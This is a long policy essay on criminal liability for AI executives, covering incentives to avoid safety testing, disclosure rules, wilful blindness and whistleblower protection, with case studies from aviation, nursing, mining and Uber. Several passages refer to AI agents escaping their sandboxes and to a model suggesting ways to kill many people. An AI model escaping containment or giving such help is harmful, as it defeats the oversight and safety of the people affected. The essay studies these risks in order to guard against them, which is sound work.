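Defensive ignorance means avoiding tests, records or questions because the knowledge could later prove guilt. It is a danger if the crime requires proof that an executive knew about a hazard. Making it a crime not to look for hazards can remove most of the incentive to stay ignorant, but only for tests that someone has thought to require or that any competent developer would run.

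### A test that only society wants

AI companies learn about their models largely through red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model do something harmful so that the company can fix the problem. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, mention that OpenAI's safety team found that early versions of GPT-4 would suggest ways of killing the most people with one dollar. OpenAI published that finding. If a murderer had later used the released model, a prosecutor could have cited the finding as proof that managers knew what the model could do, while the defence could have cited it as proof that the company had looked for the problem and worked on it. Risk memos and incident logs can also help either side, depending on what the prosecutor has to prove.

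Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and that releasing a flawed model creates a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million. A $5 million test would reveal any flaw, and repairing it would cost $100 million. Since a repair would be needed only 10% of the time, its expected cost is $10 million. Testing the model and repairing any flaw would therefore give society an expected net benefit of $85 million.

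The chief executive doesn't pay for the test but would lose a $10 million bonus if a repair delayed the launch, so running the test costs the executive an expected $1 million. Suppose it is a crime to release a flawed model with a guilty state of mind, whether or not disaster follows. Suppose also that 30% of offenders go to prison and that the executive would pay $200 million to avoid prison. Committing that crime then carries an expected penalty of $60 million, so an executive who finds a flaw will repair it. Whether the executive looks for a flaw depends on the state of mind that the crime requires.

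| What the prosecutor must prove | Expected cost of skipping the test | Expected cost of running it | What the executive does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the flaw | $0 | $1 million | Skips it |
| Recklessness, if the court thinks a 10% chance of a flaw is too small to count | $0 | $1 million | Skips it |
| Recklessness, if the court thinks a 10% chance is serious | $6 million | $1 million | Runs it |
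| Gross negligence, if skipping the test counts as negligent | $6 million | $1 million | Runs it |
| No guilty state of mind (strict liability) | $6 million | $1 million | Runs it |

If the crime requires knowledge of the danger, an executive who skips the test cannot be guilty. The executive would gain nothing from a good result and lose $10 million from a bad one. The executive therefore skips a test worth $85 million to society in order to save $1 million.

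The effect of a recklessness standard is harder to predict because it depends on how much the executive already suspects. An engineer's written warning would make a conviction more likely, so an executive who receives one has a reason to run the test, but also a reason to discourage warnings in the first place. Negligence and strict liability lead to the same choice here because the test is perfect. If the test sometimes missed flaws, an executive who had tested carefully could still go to prison under strict liability, but not under negligence.

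As with the early launch, an offence that applied only after a disaster would deter too little, because the expected penalty for a guilty release would be just $600,000. The executive would release the model even after finding the flaw, so the test would only create evidence.

### When does liability make people want to know?

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed people who can find out how much harm their activity might cause before deciding how careful to be. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, he showed that strict liability leads them to learn as much as society would want. They pay for all the harm they cause, so they gain whenever better information helps them prevent it. Under negligence, the result depends on whether courts consider only the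 precautions someone took or also whether that person should have found out more.

In a related analysis, Kaplow and Shavell conclude that a negligence rule can lead people to investigate too much. Someone who learns what proper care requires and then takes that care avoids all liability, so the information can be worth more to that person than to society.

These results concern financial liability, and they apply less well when the harm exceeds the company's value. The $500 billion company in the earlier example would gain nothing from learning whether a disaster would cost $1 trillion or $5 trillion, because either would bankrupt it.

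Insurance further weakens the incentive to investigate risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle explain that investigating is a gamble because it may reveal that the activity is very expensive to make safe. People who stay ignorant can insure against that possibility as well as the accident, so learning the truth may leave them worse off. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay anything from their own pockets.

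But nobody can insure against prison, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle say their analysis does not cover such penalties. This is a point in favour of personal criminal liability, because if guilt does not depend on knowledge, the threat of prison can make executives want information that an insured director would be content not to have.

### Compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

A legislature might respond by requiring companies to report any danger they find. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that this can discourage companies from testing. In their model, a company doesn't know how risky its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, it publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never ran the test.

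For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company earns $14 million if customers know it is safe, $8 million if they know it is dangerous, and $10 million if they know that nobody has tested it. If the company has to publish its results, testing raises its expected profit from $10 million to $11 million. If it can withhold them, customers may suspect that a silent company is hiding a bad result, so suppose a silent company earns $9 million whether or not it has tested. Testing then raises its expected profit from $9 million to $11.5 million, the average of $14 million and $9 million. The company would therefore pay for a $2 million test if disclosure were voluntary, but not if it were compulsory.

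Under voluntary disclosure, customers learn more of the good news about products, but they also buy dangerous ones whose makers have kept quiet. Polinsky and Shavell prove only that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. They reach the same conclusion under negligence, because companies take proper care and so never have to compensate anyone. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, since customers who expect full compensation don't mind how risky the product is.

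The model fits AI disasters imperfectly, because much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers, and customers might keep buying. A developer with bad test results has more to fear from regulators and prosecutors than from customers. But a duty to report dangerous findings, without a duty to look for them, would still discourage developers from looking.

Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could also regulate testing perfectly. But regulators' knowledge is limited. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their mattresses resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI regulator would leave similar gaps while dealing with a much less familiar product.

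### Companies that stop policing themselves

The law professor Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a similar problem affects how companies monitor employees, because holding a company liable for every crime its staff commit can discourage it from looking for those crimes. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) points out that American companies are liable even for clerical workers and truck drivers who disobeyed express instructions.

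When a company monitors its staff, it deters some crimes but exposes others. Suppose that without monitoring, staff commit ten offences a year, the authorities discover one, and each discovered offence costs the company $5 million. With monitoring, staff commit six offences, but the authorities discover three. Crime has fallen by 40%, but the company's annual penalty has risen from $5 million to $15 million.

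Arlen's conclusion seems to contradict Shavell's finding that strict liability encourages people to investigate. But Shavell assumes that investigating does not make punishment more likely. That is reasonable for a disaster that kills hundreds of people, because the authorities will notice it anyway. Arlen's analysis is a better guide to near misses that only the company can see, such as the intrusions Anthropic found in its own records.

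The usual remedy is to treat a company more leniently if it monitors its staff, reports crimes and cooperates. American prosecutors often postpone or drop charges in return for cooperation, and Arlen's work helped to establish the practice, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. She told the publication that deterring corporate crime requires heavy penalties for individuals, but that prosecutors often need the company's evidence to convict them.

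This bargain works best when the company can save itself by exposing an employee, and works badly when the suspect is the chief executive, who may decide what the company investigates. A legislature that wants to jail chief executives therefore needs someone else to control the evidence, such as independent directors or a safety team that reports to them.

### Would AI companies do this?

Henderson and colleagues apply the argument to AI, mainly to lawsuits over what models say, including defamation, help with crimes and encouragement of suicide. They warn that where liability requires at least recklessness, developers might avoid finding out what their models say or why. Fixing a model can create a similar problem, because a company that trains its model to stop giving a particular harmful answer also creates evidence that it knew the model could give it. They worry that the law could reward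 companies for building opaque systems so that nobody can prove a guilty state of mind.

They see a different problem with negligence. Developers may spend money on warnings instead of safety and then argue that no reasonable user would have trusted the model. This problem is more serious for false statements than for disasters, because a warning to users does not protect a stranger whose hospital loses power.

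Henderson and colleagues give no example of a developer that avoided research for these reasons. OpenAI published its red-team findings in 2023, which suggests that fear of civil lawsuits had not stopped such work, but its employees had little reason to fear prison.

The best-known allegations of this kind in the technology industry concern Meta. In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that four current and former employees had given Congress documents about research on children's safety in the company's virtual reality products. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research. Meta had changed its rules on such research in 2021, shortly after another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies of its products' possible harms. According to the report, Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers so that their communications would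 be legally privileged, or describe findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

Meta denied suppressing research. It said that the employees had combined a few examples into a false story, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including young people's safety, in the division that makes these products. That figure shows that research continued, but not how many studies the lawyers blocked or changed, or whether researchers stopped proposing the most awkward ones.

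If the allegations are true, Meta restricted research when its main worries were leaks, lawsuits and politicians. That would support critics of personal criminal liability, because a threat of prison might have made its lawyers even stricter. But it would also weaken the argument that rejecting such liability would keep research open, since a company can already have strong reasons to avoid learning about risks.

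*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted while companies followed the formal procedures. Companies can have reason to avoid unwelcome findings even when nobody expects to go to jail, because such findings can be expensive and embarrassing.

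### Wilful blindness

Courts already treat wilful blindness as a form of knowledge, but they define it narrowly. Under the US Supreme Court's test, which Henderson and colleagues quote, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court set this test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), borrowing the doctrine from criminal law. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The Court rejected the company's argument that it had not known about the rival's patent.

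An AI executive would probably meet both requirements by cancelling follow-up tests after the first results strongly suggested that a model could escape its sandbox. The doctrine also covers some cruder tricks, such as telling the safety team to report serious problems only if a lawyer asks. An executive who plans to stay ignorant takes a real risk, particularly if a colleague later testifies about the plan.

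But the doctrine would not cover the executive in the example, because a 10% chance of a flaw is not a high probability, and catastrophic risks may be much smaller. Someone who never sets up a testing team also may not have taken a deliberate step to avoid learning a particular fact. The Court intended the doctrine to be narrower than recklessness, so it can apply to executives who suspect the truth but not to those who are merely incurious.

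Courts could treat a general awareness of danger as knowledge. They have refused to do this in copyright cases. A video site that knew its users must be uploading some pirated material was not liable unless it was aware of specific examples or had wilfully avoided learning of them. Henderson and colleagues think accepting general awareness would weaken the incentive to avoid asking, because companies already know that models can produce harmful content. But every AI developer knows this, so if such awareness were enough for criminal guilt, careful and careless executives would be equally guilty.

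### Duties to test and keep records

A duty to test addresses ignorance more directly. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document how they evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing such as red-teaming. According to Kierans and colleagues, the EU's AI Office can demand access to these documents. A company without test results cannot then claim it had nothing to report.

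The European Commission also proposed that if a company in a civil case refused a court order to hand over evidence about a high-risk system, the court would presume that the company had broken its duty of care unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Imprisoning someone on such a presumption would be hard to justify, since a record may be missing for innocent reasons. But a legislature can make it a separate crime to destroy or falsify safety records, or to knowingly fail to keep them. The prosecutor would then have to prove what the executive did with the records, but would not have to prove how dangerous the model was.

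Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation protects careful companies. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which may be more than what the industry usually does. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat owner for having no working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. A developer therefore can't excuse itself by saying that its competitors don't test either, and it will need records to show that it acted reasonably. Kierans and colleagues also cite a study of nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can greatly reduce its exposure to liability.

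Their argument is convincing for a careful company facing a lawsuit but weaker for an individual facing prison. A company can show a court thousands of pages of sensible decisions, but a prosecutor may focus on the one memo that an executive read and did not act on. The argument also doesn't help a careless company, whose records would show its carelessness. South Korean employers learned to prepare paperwork that would look good in court, so a large safety file does not prove that anyone looked hard for problems.

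Suppose, in the example, that tests often give ambiguous results and that the resulting paperwork adds a 2.5% chance that a jury will wrongly convict the executive. That adds $5 million to the executive's expected cost of running the test, bringing the total to $6 million. Skipping the test would cost the same under a negligence offence, so the executive no longer has a clear reason to run it. Even a well-designed offence can therefore discourage testing if juries mistake honest records of uncertainty for admissions of guilt.

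### Disclosing more under pressure

Companies do sometimes reveal more when the authorities are watching them. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. They found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

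The first finding is evidence against the claim that pressure makes companies hide everything. A company that expects an inspector may prefer to report a violation before the inspector finds it. The second finding supports the critics, because it suggests fear of prosecution was keeping some violations hidden. Together, the findings suggest companies are most open when they expect to be caught and can gain by reporting first.

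The study measures how often facilities reported violations, not how hard they looked for them or how serious the violations were. Environmental inspectors also know what an illegal discharge looks like. An AI developer may worry much less that an inspector will discover a dangerous capability its own researchers have never tested for.

### Which offences remove the incentive?

On its own, an offence of knowingly releasing a dangerous model is the worst choice. It rightly punishes an executive who ran the test and launched anyway, but it lets one who refused to run the test go free. A legislature can close that gap by also making it an offence to knowingly skip required tests. Executives know whether the tests were run, even if they don't know what the tests would have found, so a prosecutor can prove knowledge and the law doesn't reward ignorance of the results. At the 10% conviction rate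 assumed earlier, the expected penalty for skipping the test is $20 million, far more than the $1 million it costs the executive to run it.

A gross negligence standard can cover the failure to run important tests that are not on the official list, if the law counts failure to investigate as negligence. A rule that asks only whether the executive responded properly to known dangers would again give executives a reason to avoid learning about them. A recklessness standard is less reliable because an executive who had no specific warning may escape liability. Strict liability removes the advantage of ignorance when the harm is too visible to hide, but it could send careful people to prison, and it gives companies a reason not to uncover near misses that nobody else would notice.

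None of these offences does much to encourage new kinds of safety research. If only one company has thought of a test, regulators will not have required it, and courts are unlikely to call other companies grossly negligent for not running it. The company that invents the test also risks learning something that its executives will have to act on. This is a serious drawback in AI, where researchers are still discovering what to test for.

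Immunity from prosecution would solve only part of that problem. It could remove the $5 million cost of a possible wrongful conviction, but the executive in the original example avoids the test because a repair would delay the launch and cost a $10 million bonus. The board could pay the same bonus whenever the launch happens, or it could give the decision to someone who loses nothing from bad news. An outside group such as METR could also choose its own tests and send the results to the chief executive and the board, so the chief executive could not avoid learning about the flaw by skipping the test.

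## Would employees still report safety problems?

At an AI company, an engineer will usually see a safety problem first, but the warning has to reach the chief executive, who decides whether to delay a launch. Fear of prison can lead people to withhold that warning or to pass it on faster, depending mainly on who expects to face charges. Evidence from aviation, medicine and mining suggests that prosecuting the people closest to an accident makes their colleagues less open. There is much less evidence about what happens when only senior leaders risk prosecution.

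### From the engineer to the chief executive

Suppose an engineer finds that an AI agent escaped from its sandbox overnight because she had left a network connection open. If she reports the escape, she also admits she caused it. Italy's new offence covers people who design and train high-risk systems, and the Sanders–Casar bill would apply to anyone who violates its ban, so under laws like these her report could be used as evidence against her. She may think it safer to close the connection and say nothing, particularly if nobody else has noticed.

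If she does report the escape, her manager can no longer truthfully deny knowing about it. Passing the warning on protects the manager but puts the next person up in the same position. Everyone in the chain therefore has some reason to prefer that the warning be milder, or be spoken rather than emailed.

The warning may then go to the company's lawyers, who represent the company and not the engineer. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that what employees tell company lawyers can be confidential, but the right to keep it confidential belongs to the company. The company can later give the engineer's account to prosecutors, and it may want to if they offer leniency for evidence against individuals. American lawyers normally explain this before they interview an employee, which is fair to her but unlikely to make her speak freely.

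By contrast, a chief executive who may be charged has an interest in hearing about problems early, at least if ignorance is no defence. An early warning gives the executive time to fix the problem, while a late one may come only once the police are investigating. New Zealand's workplace safety law uses this incentive directly by requiring a company's officers to make sure the company has ways of receiving information about hazards and incidents and responding promptly. In 2026 the country's High Court upheld the conviction of Tony Gibson, a former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, under the section that contains this duty.

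An executive in that position can set up a hotline, praise people who use it and promise not to fire anyone for an honest mistake, but cannot promise that the state will not prosecute the engineer. If the same law threatens both of them, the executive may become more eager to hear about the escape and the engineer less willing to describe it.

### Air traffic controllers in Denmark and the Netherlands

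Aviation authorities depend on reports of near misses because crashes are too rare for them to learn much from. In the 1990s Danish pilots filed reports voluntarily, with no protection against prosecution or publicity. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of some reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007). Publicity alone, rather than prosecution, evidently caused the fall.

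Under a law Denmark's parliament passed in 2001, pilots, controllers and mechanics who report an incident within 72 hours have immunity from prosecution and discipline for it, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who fails to report an incident can be fined, and anyone who reveals a reporter's identity without authority commits an offence. The employer can still retrain a controller or take them off duty, but only for safety reasons, not as punishment.

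Reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75% over the first two years of Denmark's non-punitive reporting system, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a Danish paper for an international aviation conference. In 2002 the regulator received 3,617 reports of all types. About 870 concerned air traffic control, including many incidents of a kind that nobody had previously reported to it. The reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft might have entered a runway by mistake, and the regulator and air traffic services acted on them.

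It is unclear how much immunity contributed to the increase, because parliament made reporting compulsory and confidential at the same time. The Danish paper also describes the protection more narrowly than SKYbrary does, as a bar on prosecuting people on the basis of their reports. For an engineer deciding whether to report a problem, full immunity would end the legal risk, but a bar on using her report would still allow prosecutors to charge her using evidence from computer logs or a colleague.

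Dutch authorities did the reverse. In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet was taking off from Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 on the runway ahead and stopped in time. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and in 2002 a court convicted them. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* reports that controllers reported 50% fewer incidents during the years of legal proceedings. In *Flight International*, Moxon quotes the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol as warning that such prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture.

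The 50% fall probably reflects less reporting, since incidents are unlikely to have suddenly halved while controllers' colleagues were on trial. Fewer incidents remain a possible explanation, because SKYbrary does not compare the Dutch figures with those of a country that prosecuted nobody. The Danish figures also fit the idea that legal exposure discourages reporting, as they fell when reports became public and rose when the law protected them.

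Dutch prosecutors later adopted a more restrained policy. They now bring charges against airlines, air traffic control and their staff only after accidents, serious incidents, endangerment or persistent violations, and only for intentional or grossly negligent conduct. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) describes the aim as a "just culture", in which people are not punished for conduct that fits their training and experience, but deliberate violations and gross negligence are not tolerated. A safety manager from the Dutch air traffic agency said at the symposium that the agency's staff now dare to be open about their errors.

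Aviation safety depends on more than fear of prosecution, which may not even be the main influence. A study for Eurocontrol, reported by FlightGlobal, found that European air traffic management had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. A Eurocontrol official attributed the exception to weak legal protection for people who report incidents. Safety rules and audits can evidently help even if many people stay silent. But another Eurocontrol official quoted by FlightGlobal thought that controllers probably left more than ten incidents unreported for each one they reported.

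AI companies, like airlines, have few disasters to learn from. But a computer may record an AI's escape even if nobody reports it, while an air traffic controller's lapse of attention may leave no trace. An engineer who stays silent therefore takes a bigger risk than a controller who does, provided someone reads the logs. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the escape in July.

### Nurses after the conviction of RaDonda Vaught

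Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, gave a patient the wrong drug, and the patient died. She reported the mistake promptly, as hospital rules required. The hospital fired her eight days later. Prosecutors charged her but not the hospital's executives, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of abusing an impaired adult. Her case resembles that of an AI engineer who reports a serious problem he or she caused.

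For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at an academic hospital within months of the verdict. The nurses said the case might make colleagues reluctant to report errors, or tempt them to play errors down or blame someone else. They were also more cautious at work. Some now waited for a doctor's written order instead of acting on a spoken one, even if this delayed treatment. An AI engineer might similarly refuse to fix an urgent fault until a manager had approved the repair in writing.

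The study interviewed only eight volunteers from one hospital, so it cannot show how common these reactions were, and it did not count error reports before and after the verdict. The nurses were also reacting to more than the prosecution. Several were most upset that the hospital had not stood by its employee, and some had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet.

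Paradiso (2022) points out in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses feared reporting long before the case. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a survey at major hospitals in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, between 50% and 60% of nurses agreed that they would rather not report a medication error than face consequences such as blame, a manager's reaction or legal trouble. Criminal law therefore adds to a fear that employers have already created, so removing the risk of prison might not make nurses feel safe.

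Kentucky responded to the Vaught case in March 2024 by giving health workers immunity from criminal liability for harm they cause through their work, with exceptions for conduct such as wilful or malicious acts. Unlike the Danish law, which protects only people who report, Kentucky's law covers honest mistakes whether or not the worker reports them. It therefore removes one reason to hide an error but gives workers no new reason to report it.

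### The Gretley mine

In 1996 miners at the Gretley colliery in New South Wales, Australia, broke into old workings that had filled with water, and four of them drowned. They were relying on government plans that showed the old workings in the wrong place. A court convicted two companies, two mine managers and a surveyor, though the surveyor won an appeal. One manager was fined A$42,000. Under the state's law, managers were guilty of their company's offence unless they could prove they had taken proper care or had been unable to influence what the company did.

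The case ended a long period of leniency. In the seven years before Gretley, 33 people had died in the state's coal mines without any prosecutions. The government then set up an investigations unit staffed mainly by former police officers, and by August 2008 prosecutors had won 33 cases under a new enforcement policy.

*Regulation and the Role of Trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) examined the effect on communication, using 151 interviews at 13 mines and others with company executives, inspectors and union officials. Inspectors recalled that mines used to answer questions and hand over documents freely, but managers had since become guarded. One inspector estimated that managers refused to talk without a lawyer in 10% to 20% of cases. Companies also brought in lawyers at the start of accident investigations, which they had rarely done before. One mining company complained that lessons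 from fatal accidents took more than two years to reach other mines because nobody would discuss the causes until the prosecution was over.

The new policy also led many inspectors to stop giving safety advice, because a company might later use it in its defence. Some candidates turned down jobs that carried personal legal duties.

Mine managers had an obvious interest in saying that prosecutions were harmful. But most of the inspectors interviewed also thought the breakdown in trust was undermining safety, and they had less reason to exaggerate. Gunningham and Sinclair found no credible statistics on whether the breakdown led to more accidents. There were too few deaths to reveal a trend, and the state had no proper database of incidents from before Gretley.

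The earlier openness had little value either. At an asbestos mine in the 1980s, inspectors routinely warned managers before a visit, which gave them time to hide the worst breaches. Companies talk freely to inspectors who never act on what they hear, so losing that kind of trust is less harmful than it sounds.

In *An Evaluation of Certain Criticisms of the NSW OHS Act*, the sociologist Hopkins (2005) rejected two of the industry's three main complaints. One was that the law presumed managers guilty, but Hopkins found that the Gretley prosecutors had in practice proved the defendants careless. The other was that the law punished people without fault, but managers who had taken proper care had a defence. He accepted the third complaint, that the court had expected unusual foresight. Most mine managers would have trusted the government's plans, so it seemed unfair to convict these managers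 for doing so.

Hopkins thought prosecutors could have avoided this unfairness by focusing instead on how managers responded to signs of danger in the days before the flood. He argued that individuals might then have been convicted without the same sense of injustice.

Hopkins did not measure reporting, so his analysis does not contradict the interviews. It does suggest that the damage came partly from the kind of fault prosecutors chose to charge. Managers told Gunningham and Sinclair that conscientious people could be prosecuted, and a careful manager who believes this cannot be open without risk. If prosecutors had charged only people who ignored warnings, a manager could have avoided prosecution by acting on them. The same rule would suit AI companies, because failing to foresee a new model's behaviour is often excusable, but ignoring an engineer who has observed it usually isn't.

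Gunningham (2007), in *Prosecution for OHS Offences*, would set a slightly different threshold, prosecuting only those who fall well short of reasonable expectations. He would also consider the size of the risk and the defendant's past record, and usually wouldn't wait for someone to get hurt before prosecuting. On that basis he would still have convicted the Gretley companies, but not the mine managers. He thinks prosecution deters individuals more than organisations but should focus on senior executives, who control budgets. One mine manager told him that a superior had overruled his objections to the mine's layout, but that he would be the one to "take the fall".

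Senior executives of large companies are hard to convict, so prosecutors who want convictions are drawn to lower-level employees, the same people whose safety reports everyone needs. A legislature can prevent this by limiting the offence to named senior officers, as South Korea does.

### Uber's hidden breach

In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and information on 600,000 drivers. Joseph Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, learned of it while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber's security. His team paid the hackers $100,000 and treated the payment as a "bug bounty", a reward companies pay researchers for finding flaws in their software. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025) reports that the hackers also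 had to sign nondisclosure agreements.

Uber's new management revealed the breach in 2017. In 2022 the company made an agreement with prosecutors to avoid charges and helped them pursue Sullivan, which illustrates how a company's interests can diverge from its employee's. A jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing someone else's serious crime. He received three years' probation (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). The appeals court upheld the convictions (Judge McKeown, 2025), and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case (*Order List*, 29 June 2026).

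The warning was passed up the company quickly. Evidence at the trial indicated that Sullivan had told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, whom prosecutors never charged. The people who knew about the breach then kept it from the authorities and the public, a failure that a hotline inside Uber would not have prevented.

Sullivan was convicted of hiding the breach, not of failing to prevent it. A security chief who understood this would disclose the next breach sooner. But many seem to have concluded that the job itself puts them at legal risk. In a 2024 survey by the security company Proofpoint, about two-thirds of chief information security officers said that they worried about personal liability, and most said that they would not join a company that didn't insure them against it. That worry may partly reflect a civil lawsuit that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American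 financial regulator, had brought before the survey against the security chief of the software company SolarWinds. The SEC later dropped the case. Worry and demand for insurance are also weak evidence of whether security chiefs now report more breaches or fewer.

Prosecutors could not easily bring the same charges against someone who hid an AI escape. Misprision requires an underlying felony, and a break-in that no human intended may not be one. Obstruction of the kind Sullivan committed requires an official inquiry. A legislature that wants executives to disclose escapes would have to create a duty to report them and punish deliberate concealment.

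### What whistleblower laws leave out

Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees from retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

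SB 53 also helps warnings reach senior leaders. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to tell an officer or director whom the report accuses. A chief executive would then find it hard to claim that a reported danger never got past middle management. Anonymity offers less protection, however, if only three people had access to the test that went wrong, because managers could more easily guess who reported it.

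New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It adds no whistleblower protection, so employees there depend on the state's general law. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a serious danger. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double back pay.

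The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive goes a little further than the American AI laws because it also protects people from liability for revealing secrets they needed to reveal, and usually for how they obtained the information. American federal law similarly gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government to report a suspected crime.

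None of these laws protects people who report a problem from prosecution for their own part in it. Unlike an innocent witness, the engineer who left the connection open needs that protection.

Suppose, with invented figures, that if she stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone else discovers the escape, and a 50% chance that she is convicted if they do. If she reports it, everyone knows about the escape, but prosecutors are more sympathetic and her chance of conviction is 10%. She would pay $5 million to avoid a conviction. Reporting also carries an expected loss of $300,000 from retaliation, which an effective whistleblower law would remove.

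| Protection for the engineer | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $800,000 | Stays silent |
| Against retaliation only | $250,000 | $500,000 | Stays silent |
| Against prosecution only | $250,000 | $300,000 | Stays silent |
| Against both | $250,000 | $0 | Reports |
| None, but a 40% chance of discovery | $1 million | $800,000 | Reports |

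With these figures, neither kind of protection works without the other. Better monitoring can also give her a reason to report, which fits Short and Toffel's finding that American facilities disclosed more environmental violations after inspections. The example leaves out conscience. Many engineers would report the escape whatever the consequences for themselves, but a reporting system should not depend on all of them doing so.

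### Immunity, leniency and rewards

The Danish system is the best model for near misses at AI companies, but a legislature would have to adapt it. Its 72-hour limit runs from the incident. OpenAI's staff could not have met that deadline in July, so for AI the 72 hours should start when the employee learns of the problem. Danish immunity also excludes accidents. An escaped agent that breaks into another company without injuring anyone could count as either an accident or a near miss, and an engineer would need to know which before reporting it.

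Safety reports should go to someone other than the prosecutor. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. The aviation regulator waives its penalties for inadvertent violations if the pilot reported within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, so it would not be enough for an engineer who feared prison. An AI version would need a body that understands the technology and a law that stops prosecutors from demanding its files.

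Cartel leniency works differently because it spares the first company to confess. A similar rule could apply to staff who know about the same concealed escape. It suits deliberate concealment by several people, who have reason to distrust each other, but it is a poor response to an honest mistake. The engineer who reports second may have just as much to contribute, and colleagues racing to accuse one another will not work well together on a repair.

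Rewards can outweigh the harm that reporting does to an employee's career. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. But it gives them no amnesty for their own violations, so a reward doesn't remove the guilty engineer's main problem, which is the risk of prosecution. Rewards might also tempt employees to go straight to the government when a colleague could have closed the connection in five minutes. The SEC reduces this temptation by treating people who report internally first as if they had contacted it that same day, provided they do so within 120 days. When an agent is loose on the internet, a sensible rule would require employees to report it internally at once and still let them qualify for the reward.

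Internal reporting channels seem useful. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied records from a large provider of corporate hotlines. Companies that used the system more, by one standard deviation, had about 7% fewer lawsuits pending over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements. Many reports may therefore be a good sign, and a regulator that treated them as proof of danger would punish the companies that listen to employees. The study can't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage complaints and attract fewer claims. Most hotline reports also concern ordinary misconduct, and few of the people who make them risk prison.

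Immunity will let some careless people escape punishment by reporting themselves. That is acceptable for an engineer's mistake, which the company can correct once it knows, but not for a chief executive who knowingly skipped required tests, launched the model and confessed as soon as problems appeared. So the immunity should cover front-line staff who report their own errors, but not executives who report the consequences of their own decisions. An executive who confesses early could still ask for a shorter sentence.

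## What would happen to people who publish code and model weights?

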